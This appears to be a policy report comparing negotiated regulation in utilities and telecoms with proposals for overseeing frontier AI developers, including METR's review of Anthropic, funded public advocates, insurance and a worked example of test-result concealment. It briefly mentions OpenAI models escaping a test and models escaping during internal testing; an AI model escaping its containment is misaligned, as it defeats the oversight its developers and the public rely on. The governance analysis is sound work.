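A regulator that could see everything a developer sees would have much less need to get information by bargaining over rules. METR's reviews partly support this. They produced a better estimate of the speed of research than Anthropic had published, and a less favourable view of Anthropic's monitoring.

But METR was looking for evidence of risk, and none of the three reviews tried to measure what a safeguard would cost the company. A regulator deciding how much testing to require needs to know that cost as well as the risk. Engineers working inside a developer could perhaps estimate the cost, but only if the developer agreed to let them.

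METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Two people with access to the same data could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold in July. Someone still has to decide how strong the evidence must be before a stricter rule applies, and the developer will want a say in that decision.

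For now, outsiders also have to negotiate for access. Anthropic improved its terms after a summer of incidents and public criticism, and it could withdraw them if the pressure eased. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full findings, which would give lawmakers the redacted evidence without Anthropic's agreement.

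## What the cases share and where they differ

METR had to bargain with Anthropic over what METR could see. In the other cases, the parties bargained over a rule for the firm to follow, and four features help explain the outcomes. The last column of the table is a rough judgement, because researchers measured something different in each case.

| Case | If talks failed | Who faced the firm | Could outsiders see a breach? | Published and reopened? | Result |
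|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofgem's menu | Referral to the Competition Commission | Ofgem, relying partly on the companies' figures | Hardly, since an honest forecast can also prove wrong | Published; reset every five to eight years | Poor |
| Florida settlements, 1976–2002 | A contested hearing | A publicly funded advocate who could demand documents | Yes, on the bill | Published; often fixed for several years | Good |
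| Florida Power & Light, 2025 | A contested hearing | Large customers, over the advocate's objection | Yes, on the bill | Published; fixed for four years | Disputed |
| Canadian pipelines | A hearing, with the return set by formula | Oil and gas companies with their own experts | Yes, in the tolls | Published; fixed for several years | Good for those at the table |
| BT, 2005 | An inquiry that could break up BT | Ofcom, with comments from rivals | Often, by comparing rivals' service with BT's own | Published; major review after ten years | Mixed |
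| Telstra before 2010 | Arbitration of one dispute at a time | The ACCC and rivals | No deal to breach | No deal to reopen | Poor |
| Hunter Valley railway | The ACCC's own judgement of the terms | Coal producers who would pay the charges | Mostly, since users see the charges | Published; five years, then extended | Good |
| US negotiated rulemaking | The agency wrote the rule alone | Environmental groups, states and others, often with less money | Only through inspections | Published; no fixed date | More learning, no clear saving in time |
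| EU code | The Commission could write its own rules | Independent experts, with critics mostly in other meetings | Seldom | Published; signatories may refuse a new version | Too early to tell |
| White House accord | No federal rule, though state laws applied | The president | Only missed deadlines | Published; no date for revision | Too early to tell |

### What goes with good results

A firm concedes more when it dislikes what would happen without a deal. BT reorganised itself under the threat of a break-up, while Telstra risked nothing by asking for too much. It also helps if both sides can predict that outcome, as Canada's formula allowed. AI developers in the United States may face a threat they cannot predict. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in its August 2026 blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration was regularly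 preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

The better bargains also involved a party that would pay for a bad deal, or represented those who would, and that knew enough to recognise one. Coal producers, pipeline customers and Florida's Public Counsel all played this role. Ofgem had no such party to help it when it set its benchmarks.

A firm's promises are more useful when outsiders can tell if it has broken them. BT's rivals could often tell, but AI incidents are harder for outsiders to track. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. The public therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI met any reporting duty it had.

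Publication explains less about why some agreements worked better than others, because regulators published good and bad ones alike. Reopening an agreement can help or hurt. BT's undertakings became outdated when its network plans changed, but Florida's companies accepted lower rates partly because customers promised not to reopen the rates for several years. A review date set in advance may be the best compromise.

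Several cases do not fit the pattern. Florida Power & Light faced a full hearing and a well-prepared public advocate in 2025, yet it avoided the advocate by settling with other customers. Ofgem also had a credible fallback, but its benchmark was too easy to influence. One of the best results for Florida's customers came in 1988, when talks with Southern Bell failed and the commission ordered a record reduction itself. There are ten cases, and several features tend to occur together, so nobody can say how much each feature contributed.

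### Why prices are a poor guide to AI safety

The clearest successes in the table came from bargaining over prices, where an auditor can check a utility's spending in its accounts. No comparable accounts show how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. Even when researchers at METR and Anthropic had the same data, they were unsure how to combine the evidence.

Regulators can also correct a wrong price after the fact. If a utility overcharges by $10 million a year for three years, the regulator can order it to refund $30 million with interest. But a refund cannot undo the harm if a safety rule is too weak and a model helps someone spread a deadly virus.

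A utility's customers are the ones who pay high electricity prices, and they can take part in the case themselves or through an advocate, but a person harmed by an AI model may never have used it. Hugging Face had no say in the test that OpenAI's models escaped from. Schuett and colleagues warn that the costs to third parties could be more than a developer can pay.

The cases also differ in how well compromise works. If one side wants a return of 9 per cent and the other wants 12, they can settle on 10.5, with each conceding half the difference. But if a model needs protection from a foreign government's hackers, a compromise that provides half that protection may stop only amateurs.

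Finally, a utility usually knows its own costs, while a developer may not know how dangerous its model is. Negotiation may then produce only a duty to investigate the risks, as the American talks on drinking water partly did.

Telecom undertakings and negotiated rulemaking dealt with conduct as well as prices. The Environmental Protection Agency's committees negotiated over pesticides and contaminated water, where the science was uncertain and many of the people at risk did not take part in the negotiations. This shows that negotiators can agree on safety rules, but the studies measured time, lawsuits and what participants said they had learned, not whether the rules made people safer. An agency can tighten a rule on water pollution after seeing early signs of harm, but an AI catastrophe might come without such signs.

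BT's case suggests a rule requiring developers to monitor the models their own staff use at least as closely as the models they sell. An inspector could compare the two without deciding how much monitoring is enough. But a developer could comply by monitoring both badly, just as Openreach gave every company equally poor service.

### A funded advocate for the public

If the people at risk cannot attend the talks, someone else could represent them. The best evidence that this helps comes from the 33 American states that created publicly funded consumer advocates for utilities. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) examined 1,349 reviews of electricity rates between 1980 and 2007. It found that regulators in states with an advocate allowed returns on equity 0.45 percentage points lower on average, which cut the average utility's operating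 income by $7.9 million. Households in those states also paid less relative to businesses.

States that created advocates may have differed in other ways, such as being friendlier to consumers generally. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, so their result is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of states but weaker than an experiment. The money is also mostly a transfer from shareholders to customers. Still, the typical advocate's office in 2009 cost only $1 million to $2 million a year and had 10 to 15 staff.

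Advocates have no power to decide a case, so their influence comes from the evidence they present. When Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois regulator for a return of 11 per cent in 2006, the Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different method and argued for much less. The regulator allowed 10.045 per cent, lower than its own staff had recommended. It could not simply ignore the expert, because a court can overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the evidence.

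Without a public advocate, the customers represented at a hearing may be those who least need help. Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario’s Energy Sector* (2016) reported that organisations of large industrial and commercial users dominated consumer representation in the province.

In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) made the general argument for adding a third party. Regulators and firms cooperate best when they deal with each other repeatedly and officials have discretion, but these conditions also encourage capture. Rotating officials or limiting their discretion makes both capture and cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed keeping the close relationship and giving a public interest group the power to watch it. In *Responsive Regulation*, they specified that the group should see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations and have the same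 right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

They also argued that some capture is desirable, for example if an industry's lobbying persuades an agency to end a cycle of evasion and punishment that hurts both sides. A third party in the negotiations could accept that kind of deal and object to one that harmed the public.

The group does not need to attend everything. Australia's federation of consumer organisations sat on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew the federation might still step in.

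Choosing the group is harder. Ayres and Braithwaite mention two ideas from other scholars. Political parties could name their preferred groups in their election platforms, or every citizen could receive a voucher to direct public money to a group. They called their own case "purely theoretical", and *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. An AI advocate that relied on developers for access, or on a few donors for money, could also be captured.

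The utility approach would need some changes for AI. The advocate's staff would need to understand model evaluations and be allowed to see secret material, so the office would cost far more than $2 million a year. A levy on developers could pay for it, as long as they had no control over the amount. Florida's experience also suggests that the regulator should have to hold a hearing and answer the advocate's evidence before it approves a rule that the advocate opposes. Even then, the advocate might have less effect than in a rate case, because experts have established methods for estimating a fair return but not for estimating the danger from an AI model.

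### Four proposals for AI

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources make regulatory capture more likely, and that AI has all three. Four recent proposals try to deal with both capture and missing information, but none centres on a public advocate.

| | Government examiners | Licensed private bodies | Developers regulating one another | Compulsory insurance |
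|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the developer refuses | Federal standards bind it anyway | It stays exposed to ordinary lawsuits | Membership is compulsory | The law requires cover |
| Who faces the developer | Officials, later joined by private verifiers | A body the developer chooses | Competitors and independent directors | An insurer, perhaps owned by the developers |
| How a breach comes to light | Tests, inspections, incident reports and whistleblowers | Yearly audits | Examinations and investigations | Inspections, or a claim after an accident |
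| Publication and review | Public frameworks; standards reviewed on a fixed cycle | Public standards; licences renewed periodically | Public comment on rules; minor changes at once | Terms can change when a policy is renewed |

### Government examiners

ARI would have the federal government set minimum standards for developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Developers would contribute to the standards but not write them. Officials would test models and inspect companies, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. A test can show that a model has become dangerous and that the developer has not responded, while an inspection can show that the developer never ran a test. Companies would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had automated their research.

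Accredited private firms could later help check whether a developer was following its framework, but only the government would judge whether the framework was strict enough. These verifiers could be captured, since developers would choose some of them and pay them all. ARI would therefore pass the fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer, rotate the examiners, and restrict job moves between examiners and developers. If two examinations of the same company differed markedly, the regulator would investigate.

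These safeguards are more detailed than those in the other proposals, but rotation has the drawback that Ayres and Braithwaite identified, and few people have the expertise. ARI's plan could also create a ratchet effect, because a developer that demonstrated a stronger safeguard could prompt the government to require it in the next cycle.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill Congress has considered, has some of the same features. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.

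### Private bodies that developers choose

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers choose among competing private regulators licensed by a government commission. A developer that met its regulator's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused its models. The protection would not cover recklessness or harm from the company's own use of a model, so a developer whose model escaped during an internal test could still be sued.

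Ball expects information gaps to remain, but thinks specialised bodies with better technology would narrow them more than a government agency could. The legal protection would give developers a reason to accept audits. It is worth most to the developers that expect the most lawsuits, who may be the least careful. Their participation is useful if the audits force them to improve, but harmful otherwise.

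Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection. Developers would then have a reason to watch each other, but Thomas objects that this peer pressure would be weak in a body with few members. A company that noticed a competitor's lapse would also have a reason to hide it, because exposing it could end both companies' protection. Ball accepts that some of the regulators' staff would come from the AI industry and might have money invested in it. He suggests requiring them to sell those investments, limiting their share of the staff and keeping recent industry employees off the boards.

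### Developers regulating one another

Thomas's proposal for an industry body would have an advantage over the others in getting hidden information, because engineers from competing companies could tell when a developer exaggerated the cost of a safeguard. Developers would lend safety staff to the committees that write audit rules, and the body would use industry fees to pay its own staff market wages.

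The same competitors would all benefit from rules that cost little to follow. Thomas mentions the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, in which dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide. Regulators responded by requiring more diverse boards, including seats for the public. Thomas would add independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a federal agency with the final say. He argues that every system risks capture and that companies already lobby in private. He also argues that an agency could watch a dozen developers more closely than FINRA watches more than 3,000 brokers. But a smaller group of companies can also coordinate more easily.

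Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They expect an industry-run scheme to set more lenient requirements, though companies might follow them more willingly. The scheme they consider is voluntary, so it would have to be lenient to attract members. Compulsory membership would remove that reason for leniency, but members would still share an interest in keeping costs low.

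### Compulsory insurance

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes requiring the few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against specific catastrophes. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. An insurer that might have to pay $2 billion would need to learn which developers were careful before an accident happened, and it could refuse cover to a developer that did not answer its questions. The specialist insurer for American nuclear plants, for example, employs engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds.

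However, insurers profit when fewer claims succeed, which can happen without any reduction in harm. Trout acknowledges that some insurers have helped clients hide damaging information. He proposes making developers liable for harm even if they were not careless, so that they would gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness. He would also prevent developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries.

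Trout prefers a mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers, in this case the developers. The developers would share expertise and suffer from each other's mistakes, but they would also own the body meant to discipline them. Trout replies that nearly all the best examples of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, and that requiring a high financial rating would discourage an insurer from charging too little.

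The insurer might still misjudge the risk. Trout finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have anticipated but badly with others. A $2 billion policy would also cover only 4 per cent of a $50 billion catastrophe, so the insurer would have little financial reason to distinguish a $50 billion risk from a $5 billion one.

### One test result under two rules

Suppose a developer must test a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. As in the earlier example, the test costs $2 million and has a 1-in-10 chance of revealing a danger that would cost $40 million in delays to fix. Releasing the model without the fix creates a 1-in-500 chance of $50 billion in damage, or $100 million on average, and other people would bear that loss.

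In one negotiation, there is no public advocate, and there will be no rule if the talks fail. The developer loses nothing by walking away, so it accepts only a rule that costs it very little. It agrees to run the test and send the regulator its own summary, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a false one. If the result is bad and the developer hides it, there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone will find out. The developer would then have to pay the $1 million penalty and spend $40 million fixing the model, so hiding the result costs it about $2 million on average. Revealing the result costs it the full $40 million, so it saves about $38 million on average by hiding it.

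If talks fail in the other negotiation, the regulator will delay every new model long enough to cost the developer $60 million. The negotiated rule would cost an honest developer only $6 million on average ($2 million for the test plus a tenth of $40 million), so it can accept a $100 million penalty for lying, which it never expects to pay. A funded advocate insists on seeing the raw test records and having an outside laboratory repeat some of the tests, which raises the chance of discovering a hidden result to 50 per cent. Hiding a bad result now costs $70 million on average, so the developer does better by revealing it.

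The table separates the effects of the penalty and the scrutiny. Revealing the bad result costs $40 million in every case.

| Average cost of hiding the result | 5% chance of discovery | 50% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million penalty | $2.05 million | $20.5 million |
| $100 million penalty | $7 million | $70 million |

With these numbers, neither the fallback nor the advocate is enough alone. A large enough penalty could make up for weak scrutiny, but it would have to exceed $760 million if the chance of discovery were 5 per cent.

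Running a shallow test for $1 million would also save the developer $5 million on average. Under the stronger rule, the outside laboratory would need only about a 5 per cent chance of catching the shallow test to make it unprofitable. Neither rule would help if even a thorough test could not detect the danger.

The stronger rule works only if disclosing a result does not cost the developer too much later. ARI proposes penalising developers for knowingly making false statements, but not merely for truthful disclosures. Under its plan, however, a disclosure could still lead to stricter requirements. In the example, revealing the result costs $30 million less than hiding it, so a developer that expected the extra requirements to cost more than $30 million would go back to hiding it. Applying the new requirements to every developer would at least keep the honest one from falling behind its competitors.
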